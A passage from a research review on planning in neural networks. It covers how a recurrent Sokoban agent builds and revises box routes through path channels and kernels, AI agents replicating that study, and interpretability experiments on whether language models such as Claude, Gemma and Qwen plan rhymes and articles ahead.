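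They counted 13,702 of these cycles in medium-difficulty levels. Most started within the first five steps, when the plan is least complete. On hard levels, the box probe's F1 score at the start of a cycle was 51%, compared with 68% at the same point in levels where the agent wasn't pacing. The score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during a cycle and by 0.60 outside one.

If the agent paces to get more computation, it should stop when it gets that computation another way. Holding it still for six steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early cycles. In a second test, the researchers held the agent still just as it was about to start a cycle, for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the path it had originally taken after the cycle for at least 30 steps. So in most cases, the cycle affected the agent's later moves only by giving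 it more time.

The researchers then trained new agents that could choose to stand still, with a smaller penalty than for moving. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more the agents stood instead of walking in circles, while the total number of steps spent standing or circling stayed about the same. The remaining cycles may be accidents. The network shows little sign of representing that it is pacing, although the researchers call all this behavior deliberate. A probe for this representation had an F1 score of only 31%, compared with 12.8% for always guessing yes.

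Pacing plausibly explains the original thinking-time result. Training had already taught the network to use spare steps before committing itself, and holding it still gives it more of them. In levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but not without them, it had been putting the first box on a target about four steps too early. In one such level, the agent without extra time pushed boxes in the wrong order and blocked one from its target. With extra time, it started with a different box and solved the level. But in another level, extra time made the solution slower because the agent put one box in place first and then backtracked for the others.

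*Pacing Outside the Box*, a forum post about replicating the network of Guez and colleagues, describes the same behaviour and calls the network a mesa-optimizer. The results here show that a plan guides the agent, but not that the network searches against an internal objective, as a mesa-optimizer would.

### AI research agents set the same problem

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (October 2026), Du and Chung gave this problem to AI agents. Their system, Station, lets several language-model agents choose their own research directions, run experiments, and read and write papers for one another. Six agents worked on this task at a time, three running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5. They received a trained Sokoban agent, the game, and the question of whether such agents form internal plans and how those plans guide their behaviour. They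 had no internet access or human help.

Before the runs, Du and Chung divided the findings of Bush and colleagues into 11 points. Station recovered an average of 8.33 points (75.8%) over three runs. It recovered 99.1% of the points about reading the plan with probes, 63.9% of those about how the plan develops, and 60.5% of those about steering. It did not find that the network extends its plan both forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. That was one of four points about how the plan develops, so Station must have recovered most of the other three, which include the finding that the network revises routes that won't work.

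Other AI research systems did much worse with at least as much time for experiments, recovering between 6.1% and 19.2%. Judging by their records, they often probed for unsuitable things early on, which spoiled their later work on plans and steering. Station makes its agents regularly review whether their work matters, and it has a supervisor agent that discourages them from changing topic too soon. Without these two features, its score fell to 57.9%, with the largest losses in the steering experiments, which build on earlier probing results.

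The score partly measures how closely the agents followed the original methods. One of the three steering points requires levels designed to have both a short and a long solution, so a team that showed the same thing on ordinary levels would lose credit. GPT-5.5 graded the reports. One of the original paper's authors checked six of them without knowing which system had written them or how GPT-5.5 had scored them, and agreed with GPT-5.5 on 64 of 66 judgements.

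A bigger problem is that some of the models may have seen the original findings in training. Bush and colleagues published their paper in April 2025, and the models' training data ends between January 2025 and January 2026, depending on the model. Du and Chung acknowledge that they can't rule this out, but note that simply asking the models didn't produce most of the findings, and that a finding counted only if the agents had experiments to support it. Chung is also an author of the original study. Du and Chung's results are good evidence that AI agents can carry out much of this kind of research, but they add only a little to the case that the Sokoban network plans, because the agents may have known what to look for.

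## How does the Sokoban network build its plan?

Probes can read a plan from the DRC's activations, but they don't show how the network produces it. To find out, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, examined the weights of the DRC(3,3) network from the 2024 study. They later published the work as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

The network is small and applies the same weights to every square of the board, so a rule found in the weights holds everywhere on the board and in every level. By contrast, each map of BT4's reasoning in chess covers only one move in one position.

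### One grid for each direction

Besides the cell state, each layer outputs a hidden state, which is a second set of 32 numbers for every square. The layer passes its hidden state to the next layer and to itself at the next tick. A channel is the board-sized grid made by taking the same one of the 32 numbers from every square. The three layers have 96 channels in total, and the researchers inspected all of them by hand.

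Many channels stand for a direction. In a "box right" channel, a high value on a square means that a box on that square will be pushed to the right. The researchers call these path channels. If the agent is going to push a box two squares right and then down, "box right" is high on the first two squares of the route and "box down" is high on the third. (In some channels the sign is reversed, and many grids are shifted by a square or so from the real board. The descriptions here correct for both.)

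| Group | Channels | What the values mark |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The direction in which a box will leave the square |
| Agent movement | 10 | The direction in which the agent will leave the square |
| Combined path | 29 | Moves in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's immediate next move |
| Entities | 8 | Targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Unclear |

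The first three groups make up the 59 path channels.

For each direction, the network has short-term channels for roughly the next ten steps and long-term channels for moves up to about 50 steps away. It needs both because two boxes may have to cross the same square at different times. Suppose the first box will go right from that square and the second will later go down. The later "down" stays in a long-term channel while the short-term "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel. Once the first box has moved, the suppression ends and the "down" value passes into the short-term channel.

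The network also has to turn box routes into moves for the player. To push a box down, the player must stand on the square above it, so one set of weights copies "box down" into an "agent down" channel, shifted up by one square. The agent channels then extend paths from the player to the boxes. The next-action channels pick out the move on the player's current square and spread it across the board, where the final layers read it. After the player moves, other weights detect its new position and that of any box it pushed, and cancel the completed step of the plan.

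### How a path grows

A kernel is a 3-by-3 grid of weights that connects one channel to another. For the square in row $r$ and column $c$, it computes

$$y(r,c)=\sum_{i=-1}^{1}\sum_{j=-1}^{1}K_{ij}\,x(r+i,c+j)$$

Here $x$ is the channel the kernel reads, $K$ holds the weights, and $y$ is what the kernel adds to the other channel. If the kernel connects two "box right" channels and its only large weight is for the neighbour on the left, a high value moves one square to the right. This matches the game, since a box pushed right arrives on the next square and can often continue. A large weight for the neighbour on the right instead extends the path backward to the square the box must have come from.

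Taufeeque and colleagues call these plan extension kernels. Some extend a path in a straight line, and others turn it, for example from "right" on one square to "down" on the next. The turning kernels have smaller weights, so a path tends to go straight until something stops it.

The network builds each path from both ends, the box and the target. The weights that process the image of the board detect each box and activate squares a few steps ahead of it in each direction. They also detect each target and activate squares from which a straight push would lead to it. Forward kernels then extend the segments that start at boxes, and backward kernels extend those that start at targets, until the two meet. Bush and colleagues had seen this pattern in their probes' predictions, and the analysis of the weights shows how it arises.

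Negative contributions stop the paths from extending through walls and past the targets. These contributions come either directly from the image or from channels that mark fixed features such as targets. The kernels therefore act as part of a transition model. They encode how a push changes a box's position, and the negative contributions rule out some impossible moves.

### How a failed path disappears

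Negative values also remove paths that the network has already drawn. To see how, we need the rule that each layer uses to update its numbers:

$$c_{\text{new}} = f\odot c_{\text{old}} + i\odot j, \qquad h = o\odot\tanh(c_{\text{new}})$$

The cell state is $c$, the hidden state is $h$, and $\odot$ multiplies the numbers square by square. The layer computes the four gates $f$, $i$, $j$ and $o$ from the image and hidden states. In this network, $i$ and $o$ can be negative, while $f$ and $j$ lie between 0 and 1.

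The network relies less on the cell state carried over from earlier steps than on the hidden state, $h$. Replacing the cell state with its average at the start of each step lowered the solve rate by about 21%, and doing the same to $f$ lowered it by less than 3%. When $i$, $j$, $o$ or $h$ was replaced with its average, the network solved nothing. The researchers therefore concentrate on the hidden state, which carries most of the plan from one tick to the next.

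At a wall, $o$ can be strongly negative. When a path reaches the wall and makes $c_{\text{new}}$ positive, the product is negative. The extension kernels then carry this negative value back along the path, just as they carried positive values out.

The researchers traced an example on a 20-by-20 level. A path growing backward from the target reaches a junction where it can continue straight or turn. It goes straight because the straight kernels are stronger. It then has to turn at one wall and runs into another. The negative value from the second wall spreads back along the path, weakening it as far as the junction. The other branch can then grow, and connects with the path coming from the box.

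When the researchers made the negative values near the second wall positive, the network drew a route straight through the wall. They repeated the test on cases from 512 levels in which a square's path value had suddenly fallen by more than half next to a negative value. Making the neighbouring value positive prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. They attribute the difference to other uses of negative values in the short-term channels, including competition between directions.

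### How one direction wins

A box on a given square can go only one way next. The short-term channels for different directions have negative connections to each other on the same square, so a high value for "down" lowers the value for "right". A small advantage grows until only one direction remains active. The researchers call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. It doesn't include the long-term channels, so the network can store a different direction there for later.

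The researchers demonstrated how the network settles on one route using a level with two equally short ones, one going right and then down, the other down and then right. Both appear during the network's first step. The "down" weights are slightly stronger, and by the second or third step only the route that starts by going down remains. When the researchers set the connections between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

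### A small example by hand

This simplified example uses invented weights, not those of the real network. A box is on B and its target is T. The correct solution is to push the box right once and then down three times. We assume the player can always get behind the box.

| B (box) | P | Q | wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| wall | M | wall | wall |
| wall | N | wall | wall |
| wall | T (target) | wall | wall |

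The box keeps "right" on B at 1, and the target keeps "down" on N at 1. All other values start at 0 and change once per tick:

- For each direction, a square receives 0.8 times the sum of the previous values on the squares just before and just after it in that direction.
- "Down" on P also receives 0.1 from "right" on B, because the path could turn there.
- If a path reaches Q, the next push would hit the wall, so "right" on Q becomes −1.
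- If both directions on P are positive, the smaller one drops to 0. No value can exceed 1.

| Tick | Right on P | Right on Q | Down on P | Down on M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1, suppressed to 0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | −1 | 0.74, suppressed to 0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | 0.74 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.74 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.8, suppressed to 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

In tick 2, the path from the box continues straight to P, and the path from the target climbs to M. In tick 3, the target's path reaches P, but "down" still loses there, 0.74 to 0.8. Meanwhile, the path to the right hits the wall beyond Q.

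The negative value reaches P in tick 4. This reduces "right" on P to $0.8\times(1-1)=0$, so it no longer suppresses "down", and the two ends of the correct route connect. By tick 6 the negative value on Q has faded, which would let "right" on P return to 0.8. But the connected squares reinforce each other and have raised "down" to 0.9, so "down" keeps "right" suppressed.

The real network is faster because it marks several squares at once from the image and runs three layers per tick, each of which can extend a path by one square. Its directions also weaken each other gradually rather than dropping straight to zero.

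### Testing the account

If the path channels hold the plan, the network should depend on the values they carry from one step to the next. The researchers tested this by replacing the values in a group of channels with those the network computes from only the previous board, starting with an empty memory. This removes anything the channels had accumulated over earlier steps but keeps what the network can compute quickly.

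| Channels without long-term memory | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 random path channels | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The random group is a useful control because it has the same number of channels as the non-path group. The result supports the claim that the long-term plan is mainly in the path channels, though the 10.5% loss means memory elsewhere matters too. The experiment doesn't test how the network builds the plan.

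The researchers also edited the channels according to their labels to make the agent choose a different move. Over 10,000 moves, editing the box and agent channels together succeeded in 88.1% of cases, editing only the box channels in 86.3%, and editing only the agent channels in 53.2%. An edit counted as a success if it could produce any alternative move, so these figures are comparable to the best-case probe results (82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent) rather than the averages. Editing only the agent channels probably succeeded less often because they affect the move only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves when the player was pushing one.

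A more demanding test of this account is using it to repair one of the network's failures. The network could not solve zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15, even with extra thinking time, because the values in its path channels fade as a path gets longer. On large boards, they disappear before the two ends of the path meet. For example, if each square kept 90% of the previous square's value, about 21% of the original value would remain after 15 squares and 1.5% after 40.

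The researchers multiplied the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2. Without further training, the network then solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25 and a 40-by-40 version of the backtracking level, which it had previously failed. But with a factor of 1.4, the plan could get stuck in a loop on that level, and the network could no longer backtrack.

This is good evidence that fading paths caused the failure, but weaker evidence for the exact role of the extension kernels, because the change strengthened all the recurrent hidden-state weights, not just those kernels. Scaling only the path channels' kernels worked less well, so other connections must also help maintain a long path.

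The detailed description comes from a single trained network. Taufeeque and colleagues can't prove that it holds for every DRC(3,3) trained on Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning, but they are fairly confident that it does, because different teams' versions perform similarly and all benefit from extra thinking time. Other recurrent Sokoban agents also seem to build their plans gradually. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), a two-layer agent starts with a less complete plan than a four-layer agent but catches up over the next few steps of the game. We would expect this if each update extends the plan a little, although the experiment doesn't show that these agents use the same kernels.

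### Why short routes win without a step cost

Training takes away 0.1 points for every step, so the agent should prefer short routes. Paths in these channels grow at a limited speed, so a short one usually connects to the target first. The winner-takes-all mechanism then strengthens it and removes the others. This timing favors short routes even though the strength of a path doesn't measure its length.

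To separate the effect of length from that of timing, the researchers set the starting hidden state so that two routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each already extended to within two squares of the target. The network chose the longer route, whose final stretch arrived with a higher value through the straight kernels. When the longer route started three squares short and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter route.

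The first choice is a mistake under the training reward, because six extra pushes lose at least 0.6 points regardless of how much of each route the network has already drawn. In an ordinary level, the network starts both routes from nothing, so choosing whichever connects first usually gives the shorter one. The path values apparently did not need to include a separate measure of length during training.

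The network does estimate future reward in an output called the critic, which helps during training. The critic probably estimates the number of remaining steps by counting active squares in the path channels. But it comes after the recurrent layers and doesn't feed back into them, so its estimate can't determine which route they produce.

### Is this search?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search, meaning that it does not compare several plans by their outcomes. They had seen the network replace one plan with another, but had not found two plans in the network at once or any mechanism for comparing plans.

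Researchers looked for a value attached to each plan by training probes to predict the critic's output. A probe that read the whole board explained at least 97.7% of the variation in that output. Probes that read single squares explained between 41.0% and 79.2%, and their predictions showed no sign of separate values for separate routes.

They also compared the network with A*, a standard search algorithm that first explores the states with the lowest total of moves made so far and estimated moves remaining. The estimate is called a heuristic. If the DRC worked similarly, it should need more thinking steps on levels where A* has to explore more states. The researchers found little relationship between the number of thinking steps and the number of states explored, but noted that the network might still be searching with a different heuristic.

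The later analysis makes both negative results less persuasive. The critic outputs a single estimate for the whole level, whereas the values that decide between routes are local and don't measure remaining reward, so a probe trained on the critic's output could easily miss them. The direction probes could also miss the competition between routes, because they learned to predict what the agent eventually did and their data left out the first five steps of each level. In the level with two equal routes, the competition ends within those five steps.

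The comparison with A* also has a problem, because A* explores states one after another while the DRC extends paths on all squares at once. Ten short dead ends may take the DRC hardly longer than one, while a single long corridor takes many ticks. Extra thinking time helped more on levels with longer optimal solutions, which fits this explanation.

There is also direct evidence that the network does something like search. It can hold two routes for a box at the same time, extend both, abandon one that hits a wall and choose among the rest. Blocking the negative values prevents it from abandoning a bad route, and removing the competition prevents it from choosing. In Leela, by contrast, researchers have found two candidate lines but no mechanism that follows and rejects one of them.

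It is less clear whether the network evaluates the outcomes of its routes. A high activation value means a path has strong support from the squares around it, and a negative one often means it has hit an obstacle. This helps show where a route leads, but is much cruder than an estimate of how good the resulting position is. The researchers qualify the comparison, describing the activations as "analogous to a *value function*" and saying in their slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, that they found "sort of a value function".

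The lack of a value function doesn't settle the question, though, because some search algorithms don't use one. Breadth-first search, for example, finds a shortest route by expanding outward from the start until it reaches the goal, without estimating how good each route is. The DRC's route-finding is similar, except that paths grow from both ends and straight lines have an advantage.

An earlier project at the same organisation, FAR AI, found an even simpler case. In *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a network solves mazes without loops by marking dead ends as negative and working back to each junction. If every branch from a junction is negative, the network marks the junction negative too. The post calls the network "technically a learned optimizer", but one with a very limited range of goals. The Sokoban network sometimes has to choose between successful routes,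 but the maze network never does, because a maze without loops has only one route between any two points.

It is reasonable to say that the DRC searches for routes for individual boxes, but the evidence doesn't show that it searches over solutions to whole levels. Much of Sokoban's difficulty comes from boxes interfering with each other, yet the network plans for each box separately and has no single representation of the future board with every box in its new place. In one simple level from the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, the agent keeps trying to push two boxes onto the same target, a plan that a search evaluating the whole board would immediately reject. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the DRC a mesa-optimizer, a claim that also requires the network to have an internal objective.

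### What remains unexplained

Taufeeque and colleagues call the 21 unlabelled channels heuristics, but nobody knows what they compute. They seem to affect the agent's move only through the short-term path channels, but they sometimes matter, especially on harder levels.

The labels on the other channels are also approximate. For the box-movement channels, a simple model based on the visible board and the agent's future moves predicted the channels' values with an average correlation of 66%. With the visible board alone, the correlation was 21%. So future moves explain much of what these channels contain, but not all of it. Some of the rest is probably rejected routes, which a model based on the agent's actual moves can't capture.

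Several behaviours have no explanation yet. When a box and a target are within about 10 to 15 squares of each other, paths tend to grow towards them rather than in every direction. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves a second, and then returns to the first to save steps. The current account doesn't explain how the network decides when to switch, which matters because the order of pushes often determines whether a level is solvable. Moving the player by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can also change the chosen plan.

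The mechanism may also be specific to recurrent networks like the DRC. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe on a ResNet, a convolutional network, and the probe predicted future box directions with an F1 score of 84.5%, close to the DRC's 86.4% on harder levels. The ResNet has no memory between steps, so it builds its plan from scratch at each one, mostly in its early and middle layers. No one has worked out whether it also extends paths from both ends.

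## Do language models plan the words they will write later?

When a language model writes, its attention heads let each forward pass use activations from earlier tokens. The model could therefore work out a word long before writing it and keep the result in its activations. The Sokoban agent similarly carries its plan from one step to the next, whereas Leela starts afresh in every position.

Pal and colleagues (2023) recovered several upcoming tokens from the activations at a single token. Hanna and Ameisen point out that *Future Lens*, the paper reporting this result, didn't describe it as planning. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) considered two explanations for why the information is there. In pre-caching, the model computes something now that will only be useful later. In breadcrumbs, the model computes what it needs for the next token, and this happens to help with later tokens too. For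 example, a model might represent that a story is about a rabbit because this helps it predict "carrot". The same information makes "burrow" easier to predict two sentences later, even though the model did nothing to prepare for it. A probe could recover later tokens under either explanation.

Rhyming couplets are a better test of planning than ordinary prose. The end of the first line restricts how the second can end, so researchers know roughly which word to look for and where it will appear. The rest of the second line also has to lead sensibly to that word.

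### The carrot and the rabbit

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a study of rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models. They gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and took the most likely token at each step. The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers expected the model to improvise, writing a sensible line and choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word. It could also have chosen a rhyme first and written towards it.

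They built a feature circuit for the word "rabbit" using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. In this version of the transcoder, a feature can contribute to the output of several later layers. The circuit led back to the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. There, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features later helped to produce that word at the end of the line.

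Several interventions on the model itself supported this:

- When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model ended the line with "habit" much more often, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit".
- They suppressed both rhymes and added a "green" feature taken from another poem, trying this at one token after another. It changed the final word only when they did it at the line break.
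- The "rabbit" features also raised the probability of the word "like" in the middle of the line, through features that are active before comparisons. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model chose a transition that suited "habit" instead.

The effect on "like" is the best evidence that this is planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense, because a representation of the last word affected the words before it.

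To test how widely this works, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, with "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." One of the listed successes for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent the animal as well as the word.

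The 70% figure shows that Haiku can write towards a word that the researchers put at the line break, but it doesn't measure how often Haiku puts one there itself. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, also notes that the researchers compared different tokens in only one poem and didn't report how strongly they steered.

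Haiku had "rabbit" and "habit" active at the same time in this couplet, but holding two candidates isn't enough to count as a search. Haiku may have produced "rabbit" only because the first line mentions a carrot, without estimating which word would give the better line. None of the interventions tested for such an estimate.

### The same couplet in Claude Opus 4.6

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers repeated the test on Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the model together. One copy turns a set of activations into a written description, and the other turns the description back into activations. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed activations are close to the originals.

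At the line break after "grab it", the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. These descriptions sometimes contain false details, so the researchers also ran a causal test. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then converted both versions back into activations and steered the model along the difference, only at the line break. With enough steering, Opus stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

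The steering worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the plan may matter most at a different layer from the one they used, or may be spread over several tokens. The example also provides little evidence about the middle of the line, since "like a" fits "mouse" as easily as "rabbit".

The couplet had been public for about a year, and without steering, Opus wrote exactly the line that Haiku had written, so it may have been recalling a published example. In that case, the line break would still contain information about a later word, but the result would be weaker evidence that Opus plans when it composes something new.

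There is very little evidence on how the strongest current models write. Opus 4.6 is the most capable model in any of these studies, and Anthropic has released stronger ones since. The other results come from open models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, most of them from 2024 and 2025. Jacopin estimates that his models, at the lower end of that range, are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size Anthropic has not published.

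### One word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. In their simplest test, the model had to choose between "a" and "an" before writing a noun. For example, a prompt about someone who handles financial records requires "an" before "accountant". All five models usually wrote "a" when it was correct. When "an" was correct, the two smallest models always wrote "a", the 4-billion-parameter model did better, and the 8-billion-parameter model did better still. Only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of these cases right.

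The smaller models failed even though they could work out what came next. In a similar test, the prompt described 5 dogs, 4 of which left, and the model had to continue from "Now there". Models below 14 billion parameters could calculate that one dog remained but wrote "there are 1 dog".

In the feature circuits, features for "accountant" were active before the model chose the article. Setting them to zero made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five corrected many of the mistakes, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", which the models write by default. Amplifying random features didn't help. The mid-sized models seem to have the same mechanism as the largest one but don't always activate it. Far fewer of these features were active when they got "an" wrong than when they got it right.

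When Hanna and Ameisen amplified the "accountant" feature while freezing all the others, its effect on the probability of "an" was much weaker. Most of the effect must therefore pass through other features, including ones that promote the articles. This counts against the alternative explanation that the feature raises the probability directly because it happens to point in nearly the same direction as the output "an". Another possibility is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit, but Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1", where they found planning too. Their reply is fair, but in both tests the model only has to look one word beyond the next.

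They found less planning in couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of them with an exact rhyme, or about 80% when matching vowels also counted. The larger models' circuits show little sign of planning at the start of the second line. Towards the end of that line, features for "near the end of a line" become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line. This brings the rhyme sound forward, and the model then writes a word that fits it.

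Some circuits in the 14-billion-parameter model contained a feature for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen used features like this to steer the opening of simple children's stories, the models sometimes produced a whole phrase to fit the word, and larger models did so more often. But such features appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

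### Steering the rhyme in 23 open models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used a simpler method that they could run on 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They collected first lines ending in each of ten rhyme sounds. For a pair of sounds such as "-ing" and "-air", they averaged a model's activations at one token over 85 lines of each kind, and used the difference as a steering direction:

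$$s = 1.5\,(\bar h_{\text{air}} - \bar h_{\text{ing}})$$

They added $s$ at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break, and let the model write the second line. At the best layer and position, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the unsteered model produced the correct one, except in a few models that rhymed poorly even without steering.

They also tested whether the earlier words of the second line prepare for the rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. With no first line to rhyme with, the model could produce the intended sound more often than chance only if the remaining words suggested it, and all the models did. For steered lines, the models produced the new sound about as often as they produced the original sound for unsteered lines, so steering had also changed the words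 before the last one.

One weakness of this test is that the steering direction may encode a topic as well as a sound. Many words that rhyme with "night" are about light or brightness. If steering towards "-ight" made the whole line more about light, the missing word would be easier to guess even if the model had not planned a rhyme.

Maar and colleagues found two attention heads in Gemma2 9B that account for much of the steering effect. In one example, the first line ends in "reddish brick", and the unsteered second line is "And stood for years, enduring every trick". Steering towards the rhyme "-ain" changes its last words to "sun and rain". Copying only the two heads' activations from the steered run into the unsteered run recovered between 59% and 93% of the steering effect in four couplets. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they make a significant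 difference only at certain points, usually near the end.

### Which token supplies the rhyme?

Haiku represented the planned word at the line break. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the same kind of representation in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

The first experiments used probes to predict which rhyming word the model will write. The rhyme comes on average about eight tokens after the line break. On ordinary text, probes predicting the token eight positions ahead did no better than a baseline that used only token frequencies. On couplets, a probe at the line break did much better. Its advantage over a probe at the first token of the second line grew with model size. In Gemma-3, the advantage rose from 0.11 for the smallest model to 0.38 for the largest. In the other two families, only the largest model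 had a clear advantage.

Then they used activation patching to see whether the models use this information. They took pairs of first lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". While a model completed the "fright" version, they replaced the activations at one token with those from the "fear" version. A patch succeeded if the second line rhymed with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear".

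In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, patching the word "fright" in the early layers often changed the rhyme, while patching the line break had no effect. Around layer 30 this reversed. At layer 33, patching the line break changed the rhyme in 63% of completions. This figure comes from only five pairs of lines with 20 completions each, and the rate ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs.

No other model showed this change. The table gives the share of completions that used the new rhyme when Ma and Rui patched one token at every layer at once.

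| Model | Patching the first line's last word | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

So Qwen3 32B and Llama-3.1-70B have information about the rhyme at the line break but apparently don't use it there. They may have it just because the line break attends to the word before it. Size alone can't explain why they differ from the Gemma model, because the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma. Ma and Rui leave the cause open.

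They traced the change in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, which carry information from the last word to the line break. Patching only the information these heads carry changed the rhyme in 57% of completions. This was about 90% of the effect of replacing all the activations at the line break in the single layer where that worked best. Patching only the top one, two or three heads, or random heads, had almost no effect.

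Jacopin tried to reproduce the Haiku result in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In three of them, he had the model write the whole last line of a four-line poem and injected a word at the line break before it. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme stayed the same. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", where "around" was the injected word and "out" was the poem's own rhyme.

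This could have been a problem with his features, which he selected because they promote particular words in the output. A feature that makes the model write "around" immediately may be a poor substitute for one that represents "around" as a goal. So he ran a second test in Gemma 2 2B without features. He took two poems that differed only in the last word of the third line and replaced all the activations at one poem's line break with those from the other. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference that could easily be chance. The activations at the two line breaks differed slightly, so they contained some information about the preceding word, but this had no measurable effect on the rhyme. Jacopin concludes that the Haiku result may not extend to models this small, and he doesn't treat his result as a refutation.

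### Why the studies seem to disagree

Three studies of planning in language models reach different conclusions, though their measurements agree more closely than those conclusions suggest. Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen find little planning in couplets, even at 14 billion parameters. Ma and Rui find that only one of their 14 models uses the rhyme at the line break.

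Much of the difference comes from where the researchers intervened. Maar and colleagues used the result from each model's best position, and every model could be steered at the last word of the first line. When they steered at the line break instead, only Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B showed a pronounced effect. Ma and Rui found the same effect in Gemma3 27B but didn't test Gemma2 9B.

Blocking attention in Gemma3 27B gave a similar result. The model rhymed badly when Maar and colleagues blocked later tokens' attention to the first line's last word and the line break at the same time, but it still rhymed well when they blocked only one, so it can get the rhyme from either position. They also point out that the Haiku study didn't analyse the activations on the first line's last word, so Haiku might use both positions as well.

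The studies also differed in what they changed. In Haiku, the researchers replaced one specific word with another, while the main experiments on open models changed only the rhyme sound, which many words share. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer between "night" and "light", which rhyme, they could change a word's probability by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. They suspect that larger models plan more strongly for specific words.

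The studies disagree about the middle of the line mostly because they tested it differently. Hanna and Ameisen steered a model towards a new rhyme, removed the last word of the second line it wrote, and let it finish the line while still steering it. They also removed the last word of the line it had written without steering, and steered the model while it finished that one. The model reached the new rhyme about equally often from both, so the steered line didn't seem to prepare for it any better. But the steering was still supplying the rhyme, so the model may not have needed help from the preceding words. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and stopped steering, so their test can detect even a weak hint in the remaining words.

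Hanna and Ameisen also found that when they kept the first line but stopped steering, the model completed the steered line with the original rhyme only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the original line. They warn that the second figure is inflated because they selected couplets that the model rhymed correctly. The two studies suggest that the words in the middle of the line favour the planned rhyme but do little to determine it.

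The results for "a" and "an" differ for a similar reason. Maar and colleagues asked questions with answers such as "an eye", steered the model towards "heart", and found that all 23 models shifted from "an" towards "a". They measured a change in how often the models used each article, while Hanna and Ameisen measured whether the model reliably chose the right one. A small model can have a weak version of the mechanism and still write "a accountant" most of the time. Maar and colleagues also put two worked examples before each question, one with each article, and kept only questions that small models could usually answer.

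One result from Maar and colleagues is hard to explain unless the model represents the later word. They asked Gemma3 27B how many of seven keys were left after four were lost. Steering towards "1" at the question mark made the model write "is" in 93% of cases and then "1" in 58%. When they put "is" into the text instead of steering, the model never wrote "1", so the steering must have affected the number directly, not only through the verb.

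### Is looking back at the first line planning?

Most open models depend on the last word of a couplet's first line throughout the second line, but this may not count as planning. A person who improvises the second line also has to know which word to rhyme with, and can check it just before finishing. If someone changed that word on the page from "fright" to "fear", the person's rhyme would change too. A model's rhyme could therefore change when "fright" is replaced with "fear" in its activations, even if the model hadn't planned the rhyme.

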